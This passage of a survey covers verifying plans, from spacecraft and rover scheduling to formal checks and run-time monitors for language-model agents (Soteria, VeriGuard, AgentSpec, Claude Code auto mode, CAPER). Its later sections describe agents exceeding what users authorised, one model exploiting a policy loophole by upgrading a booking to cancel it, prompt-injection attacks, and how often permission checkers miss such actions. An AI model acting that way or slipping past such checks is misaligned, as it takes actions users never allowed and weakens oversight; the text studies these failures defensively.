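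We can ignore energy here and assume that heating the motors takes between 10 and 40 minutes, depending on how cold the night was. The drive must start after heating ends and no more than 20 minutes later. No fixed start time works, because the rover would have to wait until minute 40 in case heating was slow, but would have to start driving by minute 30 if heating took 10 minutes. Planning researchers would say that this plan is not strongly controllable, meaning that no single timetable works for every possible duration.

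The plan is dynamically controllable, though, because the rover can wait until heating ends and then drive. A plan has this property if its executor can decide when to do each action using only what has happened so far, and still satisfy every constraint however the uncertain durations turn out.

If the rover must also take a photograph between 5 and 10 minutes before heating ends, there is a right moment for any given heating time, but the rover can't identify it until it has passed. This plan is only weakly controllable, meaning that every combination of durations has a timetable that works, but picking it may require knowing the durations in advance. Simulation can be misleading here, because if a team fixed the heating time for each run and then looked for a timetable, every run would succeed even though the rover couldn't carry out the plan.

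Dynamic controllability is the most useful of these properties and was the hardest to analyse. Morris, Muscettola and Vidal found, to their surprise, that checking it is tractable, and showed how to run a plan efficiently once it has passed the check. Morris and Muscettola gave a strongly polynomial algorithm in *Temporal Dynamic Controllability Revisited* (2005). Roughly, the number of steps depends on how many events and constraints a plan has, not on how large the durations are, so writing the durations in seconds instead of hours adds no steps.

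Another approach treats the problem as a game in which the software sets the times it controls and the environment determines the rest. *An executable semantics of flexible plans in terms of timed game automata* translates flexible plans into such games, so that an existing program, UPPAAL-TIGA, can look for a strategy that succeeds whatever the environment does. If it finds one, the spacecraft can use the strategy to run the plan. The paper's experiments were preliminary feasibility tests.

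These plans are flexible only in their timing. If the motors never warm up and the rover should do something else that morning, the software needs a new plan.

### Searching every run

A plan can also have many possible runs because it branches, or because several activities run at the same time and their steps can happen in different orders. Model checking examines all of these runs. A model checker starts from the initial state, generates every state that one event could produce, and repeats this for each new state until there are no more. If it reaches a state that breaks a rule, it prints the events that led there.

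Checking satellite commands this formally is a fairly old idea. *Verifying command sequences for satellite systems* (Peters and Ramanna, 1992) presents a design for a checker for satellite schedules at JPL, with the flight rules written in a logic for statements about order and time.

Havelund and colleagues applied a model checker called Spin to ASPEN, a JPL planner that commanded the Earth Observing-1 satellite. ASPEN builds plans in orbit, so nobody on Earth can review them all beforehand. The researchers instead checked whether its planning model permits any unsafe plan. They wrote a program that translates ASPEN's models into Spin's language.

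They first show the method on a toy rover that can drill, transmit its results and recharge. The rover starts with 75 units of power and may not go below 10. When they asked Spin for any plan that ends with a transmission, it found one in which the rover transmits before drilling, because the model did not require the rover to have data to send. Once they added that condition, no plan was possible. Drilling uses 70 units, transmitting uses 30 and recharging adds 25, so doing all three would leave the rover with no power.

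The researchers then raised both the starting charge and the battery's capacity by 10 units, and Spin found a sensible plan. It also confirmed that no plan let the rover transmit without drilling first. Raising the numbers is harmless in a toy example, but changing the model does not give a real rover more charge. When Spin finds no plan, an engineer has to find out whether the model is wrong or the task is impossible.

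The satellite's own model had more than 100 activities and ran to about 7,300 lines. Its designers worried that two imaging instruments might try to use the data recorder at the same time. Spin found no violation in a search of 10 million states, which took 11.6 minutes on one processor, or in a longer search of 2.5 billion states, which took 2.6 days (or 8 hours on eight processors).

That is strong evidence but not a proof, since neither search covered all the states. To save memory, Spin kept only a compressed record of visited states, so it could mistake a new state for an old one and skip it. The translation also left out durations and fractional numbers. Without them, Spin can still check a rule that two instruments must never use the recorder together, as long as the search considers every order of events, but it could not check the 20-minute heating rule.

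Complete searches are difficult because the number of states grows so fast. Thirty on-off switches have over a billion combinations, and each extra switch doubles the total. In *A Robust Compositional Architecture for Autonomous Systems*, Brat, Denney and colleagues suggest splitting the proof into parts. To prove that a system made of parts X and Y has some property, engineers can prove that X always behaves in a certain way, and then prove that the system has the property as long as X behaves that way. For instance, they might prove that a power controller never cuts the heaters during a drive. They could then check the drive software using that fact in place of a full model of the controller. In early trials on models of spacecraft docking, this method was much quicker than checking the whole model at once.

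Model checking has a better record on the software that runs plans. At NASA Ames, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues used Spin on autonomous flight software for deep space and found five concurrency errors, which appear only when the steps of two processes interleave in a particular order. The developers acknowledged that testing would not have found them. Simplifying the code and translating it into Spin's language took a lot of manual work.

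Mistakes can also enter during translation, and a model checker examines only the translated version. *Improved modeling and validation of command sequences using a checkable sequence language* (Stone, Carter and colleagues, 2012) describes an attempt at JPL to remove this step. Engineers write the command sequence, the spacecraft model and the flight rules in the same language, with the flight rules as assertions (statements that must be true when the sequence reaches them). The team used model checking, alongside simulation or in place of it, to cover more of the possible paths through a sequence than simulation does. They tried the language on flight rules and models from real missions.

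### Checking one command file

Each command sequence for LADEE, a NASA spacecraft that orbited the Moon in 2013 and 2014, was a list of tens to hundreds of commands with no loops or branches. A sequence could execute in only one way, so a checker could read it from top to bottom without searching through alternatives. *A Flight Rule Checker for the LADEE Lunar Spacecraft* (Kurklu and Havelund, 2020) describes the checker that the operators used throughout the mission.

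The program turns each flight rule into a small state machine. One rule, from an earlier trial by Barringer, Havelund and colleagues in *Checking Flight Rules with TRACECONTRACT*, requires a radio amplifier to warm up for 300 seconds before the transmitter comes on. A checker for this kind of rule records the time of the first command and compares it with the time of the second. Other rules require the checker to keep track of the spacecraft's mode. For example, to enforce a ban on firing the main thrusters during fine pointing, it has to track every command that changes the pointing mode.

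Kurklu programmed 37 rules for LADEE, and the operators used 31 of them. The person who had been in charge of command sequencing said the checker found errors "perhaps every other command sequencing cycle". This is one person's recollection, and it does not show how serious the errors were or whether other checks would have caught them. The number of faults the checker missed is also unknown. Still, the recollection suggests that trained people writing short sequences broke written rules quite often.

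### A checker on board a satellite

*Formal Approach for the Verification of Onboard Autonomous Functions in Observation Satellites* (Mussot, Dal Zilio et al., 2020) is about letting a satellite change its own plan. Operators normally send an Earth-observation satellite hundreds or thousands of timed commands, in uploads that are possible only four to eight times a day. Between uploads, the satellite can't take on an urgent request or skip a photograph when clouds arrive. But if onboard software makes a mistake when rewriting the commands, the satellite may shut down all nonessential systems and turn its solar panels to the Sun, and returning it to work can take days.

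Proving the onboard planner correct would be very difficult, because it uses complicated optimisation methods to balance photographs, memory, pointing and downloads. The researchers treat it as untrusted and put a small verifier between it and the rest of the satellite. The verifier accepts or rejects each finished sequence before it runs.

The verifier's model has a state machine for each piece of equipment and each function. The modulator, which prepares the radio signal, can be off or on, and switching takes a fixed time. It may receive the command to switch on only if the amplifier is already on. The memory output and the modulator must both stay on throughout a download. The verifier moves through the sequence one tick of the satellite's controller at a time, updates all the state machines and rejects the sequence at the first violation.

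The verifier can work this way because the model has no uncertainty. Every delay is fixed or stated in the command, so a sequence has at most one run and the verifier never has to search the full set of states. The researchers also considered jumping from one event to the next, which is faster, but they worked mostly on the tick-by-tick version because its code is easier for people to review.

The verifier should be sound, meaning that it accepts only safe sequences. Accepting an unsafe one is a miss. The verifier should also be as complete as possible, meaning that it accepts as many safe sequences as it can. Rejecting a safe one is a false alarm, and a verifier that rejected every sequence would be sound but useless.

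Mussot and colleagues built their model from the specification of AGATA, a French test platform for autonomous spacecraft, and did not fly it. They turned three pages of requirements into a two-page model, from which their tools generate the verifier's code. The last stage uses compilers that others have certified, but they had not proved the translation before it correct, so people still have to review that translation's output. The trial showed that such a verifier is small enough to build and review. They do not report how many faulty sequences it caught or missed.

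The fixed delays suit a satellite whose equipment switches on in a known time, but they would suit a rover much less well, because the time it takes to cross a patch of sand isn't known in advance.

### What a proof takes as given

A proof holds only for its model and the stated rules, and the model includes the starting state. After VAL had accepted the repaired Beagle 2 plan, Howey and colleagues ran the same plan from a state with the battery close to its minimum. VAL rejected it because the instruments drew more power early in the morning than the solar panels supplied. Both verdicts were correct for their starting states, so operators who want to rely on the first need to know how much charge the lander actually has. LADEE's checker also took the spacecraft's expected state as an input.

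The rules can be wrong too, or missing. When Kurklu translated LADEE's flight rules from English into code, one of the biggest difficulties was working out which command parameters the English referred to. If she had picked the wrong parameter, the program would have checked a different rule without any warning. Some rules don't fit this form because they concern neither the order nor the duration of commands. Barringer and colleagues mention the rule that an instrument must never point at the Sun, which may be better checked with a simulator.

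So somebody has to check the model, and wrong models have contributed to the loss of spacecraft. Comparing the satellite verifier's model with the written requirements takes people one day. The researchers kept the model short and generated diagrams from it so that satellite experts with no training in formal methods could do the comparison. This review can show that the model matches the requirements document, but not that the document matches the satellite.

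Mussot and colleagues also propose generating large sets of test sequences from the verifier's code and running them on the AGATA simulator. If the verifier accepts a sequence that causes a safety violation in the simulator, one of the two must be wrong. These tests would catch many mistakes in the verifier's model. But the simulator is also a model, and if its builders copied the same mistaken delay from the same document, the tests would not reveal the error.

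## Formal verification of plans written by language models

Soteria, which He and colleagues built, checks a language model's plans much as Mussot and colleagues' verifier checks a satellite's commands. It works with agents that handle airline bookings, shop orders and files. But airlines and shops write their rules in ordinary language, so someone first has to translate them into logic, and a mistake in the translation can make a correct proof misleading.

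### Contracts and policy specifications

A tool contract covers a single tool call. It states a precondition on the tool's inputs and a postcondition that the result must satisfy. For example, a payment tool's contract might require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee a confirmation number.

Rules about how calls relate to each other go into policy specifications. The airline's rule that the agent must check for flown flights before it cancels becomes:

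∀c : Cancel. ∃d : NoFlown. d ≺ c ∧ d.reservation = c.reservation ∧ d.result = true

In words, every call c that cancels a reservation must come after a call d that checked the same reservation and found that the customer had not yet taken any of its flights. Other specifications concern where a value comes from. One requires the agent to calculate a refund from a reservation it has looked up, so it can't make up the amount.

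A language model drafts the contracts and specifications from the policy document and the tools' descriptions. People then correct the draft and go through the policy clause by clause to add whatever is missing. He and colleagues spent a few hours on each of three sets of tasks and produced 24 formulas for the airline, 33 for a retailer and 41 for a mixture of file, database and other computer work.

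### The plan as a program

The planner, which is also a language model, writes its plan in a small language that resembles Python. Each step is a state. In the faulty cancellation plan described earlier, the lookup, the calculation of the booking's age, the 24-hour test and the cancellation are separate states. The conditions in the 24-hour test are guards, which determine which state comes next. Soteria rejects plans with loops, so the checker can work through the states in order.

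A plan can also use sub-plans for standard procedures. The request "cancel my reservation and refund me" needs one for cancelling and one for refunding. Soteria proves each sub-plan separately and then treats it as a tool with its own contract, so it can prove the main plan without re-examining the sub-plan's steps.

Some choices, such as picking a suitable flight, can't be expressed as a formula. The plan can leave these to the language model and state a condition that the answer must meet, for example that the flight has enough seats for everyone. The proof assumes that the condition holds, and Soteria tests it when the answer arrives.

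### What Dafny has to prove

Soteria translates all this into Dafny, a language with a verifier that tries to prove that statements about a program hold for every possible input. For each state s, it builds a formula Σ(s) that describes everything known when the plan reaches s. After the lookup, for example, Σ contains whatever the lookup tool's contract guarantees about the reservation.

Dafny has to prove that every tool call meets the tool's precondition. For a call in state s under guard g, it must prove Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P, where P is that precondition.

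The plan must also never get stuck. In any state with guards g₁ to gₙ, at least one guard must be true, so Dafny has to prove Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ. The cancellation plan passes because it covers both "24 or fewer" and "more than 24". If the planner had written "fewer than 24" and "more than 24", the proof would fail because neither guard would be true for a booking exactly 24 hours old. Soteria also looks for states that no run can reach.

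Finally, every possible run must obey the policy. To check this, Soteria adds a log of calls that exists only within the proof. Each entry records a call's position in the run, its inputs and its result. Dafny has to prove that the log satisfies every specification at each point where the plan can end, whichever branches led there.

The cancellation plan fails because the specification requires a check for flown flights before every cancellation, and the log for the branch that ends by cancelling contains a cancellation but no check. Soteria reports to the planner which rule failed, and the planner can add the check after the lookup and retry up to eight times.

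Sub-plans made this much easier. With them, Dafny verified 65 of 68 plans within the retry limit, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

### Checking again as the plan runs

The agent may depart from a plan that Dafny has verified. By default, Soteria shows the agent the remaining steps as a flowchart but lets it call other tools. If a customer asks about a second reservation halfway through a cancellation, the agent can look it up even though the plan has no such step.

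A monitor checks each call against the contracts and specifications and blocks any that would break one. The agent then receives the reason and can use the flowchart to find an alternative. If no plan passes within the retry limit, the agent uses the best partly verified one, and the monitor has to catch any remaining violations. Soteria also has a strict mode, which runs only fully verified plans. In this mode the agent can make only the calls that the plan allows at that point, so the harmless second lookup would be blocked.

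One rule for file tasks requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. When the agent is about to write, the monitor can't determine whether it will read the file later, but Dafny can still prove that every successful run of the plan includes that step.

### How well Soteria worked

He and colleagues ran 207 tasks with four language models. They compared Soteria with an unguarded agent, with NeMo Guardrails, in which a second model judges each call, and with two systems that check calls against written rules, AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts. A success had to complete the task and break no specification. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four:

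| Tasks | Success with Soteria | Best success without it | Cost per task with Soteria | Cost per task unguarded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline (50) | 88.0% | 56.0% | $0.80 | $0.32 |
| Retail (114) | 90.4% | 46.5% | $0.64 | $0.37 |
| Files and documents (43) | 18.6% | 11.6% | $0.43 | $0.97 |

Airline and retail tasks cost more because Soteria writes a new plan after each customer message. The file tasks need only one plan, which helps the agent avoid some wasted steps.

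Soteria had no violations with any model, largely because its monitor blocks calls using the same formulas that He and colleagues used to count violations. The success rates are more informative. Soteria completed more of the airline and retail tasks than the unguarded Opus, which completed 64.0% and 53.5% of them, respectively, even when runs that broke a rule count as successes. By the same measure, Soteria did worse on the file tasks, where the unguarded agent completed 30.2%, though more than half of those runs broke a rule.

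Much of the improvement in retail seems to come from having a plan, whether or not it is verified. The unguarded Opus made the expected change to an order in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, and in 23 tasks it gave up and transferred the customer to a person. With Soteria, it always made a change when the task needed one. An unverified plan might have had the same effect, but He and colleagues tested unverified plans only on the airline tasks.

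There, the researchers added Soteria's parts one at a time. With GPT-5.4-mini, unverified plans led to 13 violations. Adding Dafny's proofs reduced this to 10, adding sub-plans raised it to 12, and adding the monitor reduced it to zero. With Gemini 3 Flash, violations fell from 27 to 24, then 22, then zero. Since Dafny can verify nearly all plans that use sub-plans, most of the violations left before the monitor was added probably came from agents that didn't follow their plans.

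Soteria's advantage over run-time checks alone is also uncertain for weaker models. In five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and only three retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% success and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. However, AgentSpec let through an average of 4.4 violations per run.

### Three other systems

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) verifies the program that checks an agent's actions, rather than the agent's plan. A language model turns a safety request into formal conditions and a short program that allows or denies actions. A verifier called Nagini proves that the program meets the conditions, and the program then checks each action at run time.

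*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a program for checking agents whose developers have laid out the possible steps as a graph. The program, AgentProof, reads the graph from the developer's code and searches every path for dead ends, missing human approval and violations of rules about the order of steps.

*VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) checks household robots' plans. A language model translates the robot's instruction into a logical formula, and a program confirms that the formula's syntax is valid. A language model then reads the plan a few actions at a time, with some terms from the formula as hints, and adds, moves or removes steps. No program proves that the plan satisfies the formula.

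| System | What it checks | Who writes the rules | Sound plans or actions rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soteria | Every run of a plan, then each call | A model drafts them and people correct them | Not reported; 3 of 68 plans failed verification |
| VeriGuard | The checking program, then each action | A model, which can ask the user about ambiguities | 5% to 9% of blocked actions in a web test, none in a hospital test |
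| AgentProof | Every path through a workflow | Developers (the researchers, in the tests) | One clear false alarm; impossible paths not measured |
| VerifyLLM | A few steps of a plan at a time | A model translates the instruction | None, since it rewrites plans |

VeriGuard stopped every attack in a test where attackers tried to manipulate agents through prompts, tool results and stored memories. Without a defence, 51.9% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded. Asking a language model whether each action was allowed also stopped every attack, but the agent completed more of its tasks with VeriGuard (63.3%, compared with 40.2% for the simpler defence). When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's parts one by one, successful attacks fell to zero before they added the formal proof.

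How VeriGuard responded to a violation also mattered a good deal. Ending the whole task stopped all attacks but also all useful work. Warning the agent and asking for a new plan let 11.9% of attacks through. VeriGuard did best when it gave the warning and blocked the suspicious tool call.

Xavier and colleagues tried AgentProof on 18 workflows that they wrote themselves, some with deliberate faults. It found structural defects in five, including a branch where an email agent drafted a reply but had no step for sending it. It also flagged ten workflows that had no human approval step. By the paper's precision figure, three of those were clear faults, one was a false alarm, and the researchers considered the other six arguable. Whether a workflow needs human approval depends on what it does, which the graph doesn't show.

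Logic added very little to VerifyLLM. Removing the translated formula raised the average number of ordering errors per plan from 9.47 to 9.80, while removing the language model's review raised it to 16.48. Even with both, the revised plans lacked about ten of the actions in the reference plans.

### Correct proofs of the wrong rule

Grigorev and colleagues give an example in which "Heat water, add tea, serve" becomes:

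F(heat_water) ∧ F(add_tea) ∧ F(serve)

The formula is written in linear temporal logic (LTL), in which F means "at some point". It requires all three actions but allows them in any order. If a robot planned to serve the guest an empty cup, then add the tea and finally heat the water, a verifier could still correctly prove that the plan satisfies the formula.

The same thing can happen with a safety rule. One of AgentProof's rules, "Deploy approval", requires approval at some point after the agent deploys software, so a workflow that deploys first and requests approval later passes. By the paper's definition, the checker reports a violation only if a second deployment comes before any approval, so a workflow that deploys once and never requests approval would also pass. AgentProof's rule language can't refer to earlier events, but a separate check can confirm that every path to a chosen tool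 goes through a human step.

Soteria's printed formulas have a similar gap. The airline pays $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. One formula accepts either amount, and another requires a cancelled or delayed flight, but neither checks that the amount matches what happened to the flight. An agent that gave two passengers on a delayed flight $200 instead of $100 would satisfy both formulas.

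How often models make such mistakes depends on the model and the text. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark where GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote valid PDDL 96.1% of the time but got the meaning right only 24.8% of the time. A model trained for the task reached 34.2%. For LTL, *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports that 93.7% of its system's formulas had valid syntax and 27.8% had the right meaning, while general models from 2024 reached at most 15.4%.

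Other tests give much better results. A small open model with symbolic checks reached 78.6% in *LTLGuard* (2026). *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found that recent models scored close to perfect on most of its requirements, but often reversed the if-then in one requirement. This mistake would turn "if the agent deploys, someone has approved" into "if someone has approved, the agent deploys", which permits deployment without approval. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) found that success falls as the texts and formulas become more complex.

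Even a low error rate per rule can be a problem, because every rule in a policy must be right. If a model had a 95% chance of translating each of the airline's 24 rules correctly, and its errors were independent, it would have a 29% chance of getting all 24 right.

An error that makes a rule too strict is also much easier to notice than one that makes it too loose. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) describes an aerospace requirement for which GPT-4o's formula wrongly required an output as soon as the system entered a certain mode. A rule this strict will reject sound plans, and somebody will probably complain, while faulty plans that pass a loose rule go unnoticed.

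### Can people catch these errors?

Defenders of formal checking reply that people need to review a short list of rules only once and can then reuse it for thousands of plans. Twenty-four formulas are easier to review than every plan an airline's agent will write. But He and colleagues had reviewed their formulas before they audited the test results, and they still found wrong and missing specifications during the audit.

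Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people, some of whom knew formal methods, whether sets of formulas would keep an agent in a capture-the-flag game out of harm and let it complete its task. The participants were right 45% of the time on average. They tended to approve the formulas, so they did worst on the invalid ones. Reviewers of a policy may well do better, because comparing one formula with one sentence is easier than predicting an agent's behaviour from several formulas.

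Asking the user about ambiguous phrases also helps. In one test that Dantas and colleagues report, this raised the share of correct translations from 44.4% to 86.1%. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) has a model translate each formal rule back into ordinary language without seeing the original. The compensation formula would come back as something like "pay $100 or $50 per passenger", and a reviewer comparing this with the policy might notice the missing condition.

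Comparing rules one at a time will not reveal a missing rule. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) reproduces the airline policy from an earlier version of the benchmark. That policy requires the customer to say yes before the agent changes a booking. None of Soteria's 24 formulas covers this requirement, because they refer only to tool calls and the customer's answer is in the conversation. *PolicyGuard* (2026) likewise classifies several of the airline's rules as dependent on the dialogue.

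Loopholes are even harder to find. In one test, the unguarded GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a reservation to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. He et al. count the upgrade as a violation, but none of their 24 formulas forbids it. The agent could satisfy all of them if it also looked up the upgraded reservation and checked for flown flights before cancelling.

Tool contracts are safer to reuse than policy rules because running the tools tests them. Soteria compares each result with the tool's postcondition and stops the task if they don't match, so it has a good chance of catching a wrong guarantee. A policy rule that is too loose never causes such a mismatch.

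Run-time enforcement catches agents that stray from a proved plan, as the airline tests showed. But Soteria's monitor uses the same specifications as its proofs, so neither would stop the $200 payment.

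## Checking each action as it is taken

Soteria's monitor can check an agent's tool calls even when no plan has passed verification, and some designers would rely on such checks alone. They argue that nobody can list most of an agent's later actions at the start, because those actions depend on what it finds as it works. An agent repairing a program might run the tests, open the file named in the error message, and fix any faults it finds there. Neither the agent nor a reviewer knows which file that will be until the tests have run.

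*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) writes the agent's action at step i as aᵢ = Δ(u, sᵢ), where u is the user's request, sᵢ is the agent's current picture of the situation, and Δ is the language model's choice. The agent updates sᵢ after each action, so every action after the first depends on a result that doesn't exist until the previous action has run. If each action could have only five results, a plan for ten actions would have to cover 5⁹ (nearly two million) possible runs.

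A plan can avoid the branches by leaving these choices open, but then approving it determines very little of what the agent will do. Wang and colleagues object to methods that only assess risk beforehand, because those methods can't stop an agent that later departs from the predicted behavior.

Even an exact command can be hard to judge in advance. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", which removes a program's old build files and rebuilds the program. A project file called the Makefile defines what "clean" deletes, which could be just the build folder or could be the source code and its history. A reviewer could read the Makefile when approving the plan, but the agent might change it before the command runs.

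### Rules, policy engines and second models

The simplest run-time checks are permission rules, which list actions that are always allowed or always blocked. They are quick and predictable. In Claude Code, a company can ban an action, and according to Anthropic nothing can override the ban. But a broad rule may permit far more than its author intended. If a user allows every Python command, the agent can do anything a Python program can do, so Claude Code's auto mode ignores rules like this.

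A policy engine is a program that tests each tool call against written conditions. These can refer to the details of the call, such as the amount of a payment, and to what the agent has done so far. The same call and history always produce the same result, but the engine catches a hazard only if somebody has anticipated it and written a condition for it.

Some products have a second language model read the user's request and the proposed action, and decide whether the user authorised it. The model can respond to situations that no rule covers, but it is less consistent than a rule. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's checker three times on the same 24 unauthorised actions, and the checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

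### AgentSpec

AgentSpec is a policy engine with its own small language. Each rule specifies a triggering event, the conditions to check, and what to do if they are all true. In one example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The rule triggers just before any bank transfer and checks whether the recipient is a verified family member. The money goes through if Bob is the user's son, but the agent has to ask the user first if he is a new colleague with the same name. Other rules can stop the task, run a prescribed action, or make the language model reconsider.

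Wang and colleagues wrote rules by hand for 25 kinds of risky code, then gave a coding agent 30 risky instructions for each kind. The agent tried to run code for 422 of the 750 instructions, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs. Another 58 did not contain the flaw the instruction called for. The rules missed at most 31 of the remaining 364 programs, or 9%. Of those 31, 22 had side-channel flaws, in which a program reveals a secret indirectly, for example through its running time. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged about one in six harmless.

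The researchers also tested AgentSpec on a household robot. Without AgentSpec's rules, the robot carried out 79% of the hazardous instructions in the worst of ten categories. With the rules, it carried out none in any category, and its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. The rule checks took milliseconds.

These rules had an advantage because the people who wrote them knew which hazards the tests would contain. OpenAI's o1 model also wrote rules for the robot, working from a sample of the hazards. About 96% of the alarms its rules raised were correct, but the rules missed 29% of the risky cases.

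### Automatic approval in coding agents

Claude Code's auto mode combines permission rules with a second model. Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) dates it to 24 March 2026. Anthropic made it the default on several paid plans that August, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the order of the checks. Tools that only read or search files can run immediately. Edits to files inside the project can also run immediately, because the user can review and reverse them later. Nearly everything else, including shell commands, goes to the second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier.

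The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the results of tool calls, which may contain instructions planted by outsiders. The classifier first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, with a bias towards blocking, and reasons at length only if it decided to block.

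Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, and misses on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The quick answer alone would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of the overstepping actions. With the longer reasoning, false alarms fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%. Because the 17% is based on only 52 actions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

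In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not obviously agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand. Most false alarms lead to only one retry, which limits the disruption.

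Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in a study where paid human testers caught 13.6%. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the code and where it was going. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

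Yang and colleagues got much worse results on 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Claude Code's checker missed 54% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, Qwen Code's missed 80%, and OpenAI Codex's missed 93%. The three checkers also blocked 10% to 37% of the authorised actions.

The main reason is that the tasks deliberately leave out part of what the user wants. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't mention that it may delete only the user's own files. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. More capable checkers did not consistently do better, which is unsurprising given how often the rule was missing.

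The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and part of the software the agent could touch. On the same actions, the miss rate fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the false alarm rate fell to 2% or 3%. When the agents repeated the tasks with this sentence in the request, none attempted an unauthorised action in 384 runs.

Stating the limits beforehand prevented more trouble than checking actions against unstated limits. But Yang and colleagues took the stated limits from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct. Real users will forget some limits, and the researchers did not test how that affects the result.

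Some mistakes remained even when the limits were clear. Codex's checker rates how well the user authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run it rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk but approved 16 of them, usually because the damage would be small or reversible.

### Trying a command before approving it

CAPER, the system that Wu and colleagues built, deals with the Makefile problem by running each shell command before deciding whether to approve it:

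1. It saves a snapshot of the container, an isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there without network access, and records which files the command reads or changes and any attempts to connect to other computers.
3. It condenses the record into a short report.
4. A second model compares the report with the user's request, and allows or blocks the command.
5. If the model allows the command, CAPER keeps the changes. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

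The researchers tested this on 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that also destroys a file it shouldn't. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. An approver that reads only the conversation can't distinguish the two versions, so it has to approve both or block both.

| What the approving model receives | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
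| --- | --- | --- |
| No approval step | 71.6% | None |
| The conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and the observed effects (CAPER) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the effects prevented slightly more harm than observing them, but the approver's remaining uncertainty led it to block most of the safe counterparts of the dangerous tasks too. With the best of the six existing systems compared, 35.3% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. That system shows the agent what each command changed and relies on the agent to undo any damage. With Claude Code's auto mode, 62.7% ended in harm.

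Wu and colleagues designed these tasks around the kind of harm CAPER is good at finding. SABER is a fairer test because other researchers built it and its 682 tasks cover many kinds of harm. On SABER, CAPER reduced harmful outcomes from 19.7% without approval to 6.7%, and none of the other systems got below 14.8%. The share of tasks the agent completed safely also fell, from 57.4% to 48.6%, because the agent declined or stopped to ask more often. Approval took a median of 3.2 seconds per command, about the same as without the report.

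CAPER can restore files in the container, but it can't recall an email or undo a change to someone else's server, so it cuts off the network during the trial. Because it checks one command at a time, its report may miss damage that builds up over several.

### Why Perseverance schedules its own day

Mars rover teams also had to write plans without knowing how the day would go. Parjan and Gaines explain in *In OBP We Trust* that earlier rovers followed a master sequence that fixed when to wake up, heat the motors, start each activity and sleep. The fixed times allowed for the worst case, and on Curiosity, activities took an average of 28% less time than allotted. A rover that finished early usually had to wait for the next fixed start time, using energy while idle.

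On 5 October 2023, Perseverance switched to the On Board Planner, the scheduling software mentioned earlier. Operators now send it up to 100 activities, each with a priority, an expected duration and a time window in which it may run. They can also set constraints, such as a minimum battery charge, or a rule that one activity must finish before another starts. The planner schedules the activities, along with the rover's motor heating and sleep.

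The rover's scheduler goes through the activities in order of priority. For each one, it looks for a time that satisfies the constraints and puts the activity there, without reconsidering earlier choices. This can miss the best schedule, but a thorough search would take too long on its 133 MHz processor, which also has to run a lot of other software.

A second program, the plan controller, adjusts the schedule as the day goes on. If a drive ends early, the controller can start the next activity sooner. If the motors are colder than expected, it can extend the heating and delay the drive. When a delay becomes too long, the controller removes the activity and the planner makes a new schedule. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*, report between 5 and 55 rounds of scheduling per sol, averaging about 16.

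### Reviewing the limits and the planner

Operators on Earth no longer have a final schedule to approve at uplink. They review the activities, time windows and constraints in each plan, and rely on the planner to respect them. JPL therefore had to test the planner much more thoroughly than it would test a single day's commands.

The tests for the first release covered 154 requirements in 32 verification activities, which are groups of related test cases. In one test, activity C could run only if activity A had succeeded and activity B had finished. An engineer made A fail partway through the simulated day. The planner correctly dropped C and still ran two later activities that did not depend on it.

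Small differences in temperature or duration can produce very different schedules, so the team couldn't test every possible day. Reich and Chien explain that the team mostly tested one capability at a time. It also converted plans that Perseverance had already carried out on Mars and had the planner schedule them in simulation. Most tests used software alone, and others used a copy of the flight computer or the rover's twin on Earth.

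The designers also proved that the scheduler always finishes. To make this possible, they replaced a calculation that searched for the roots of an equation with a simple table of heating times.

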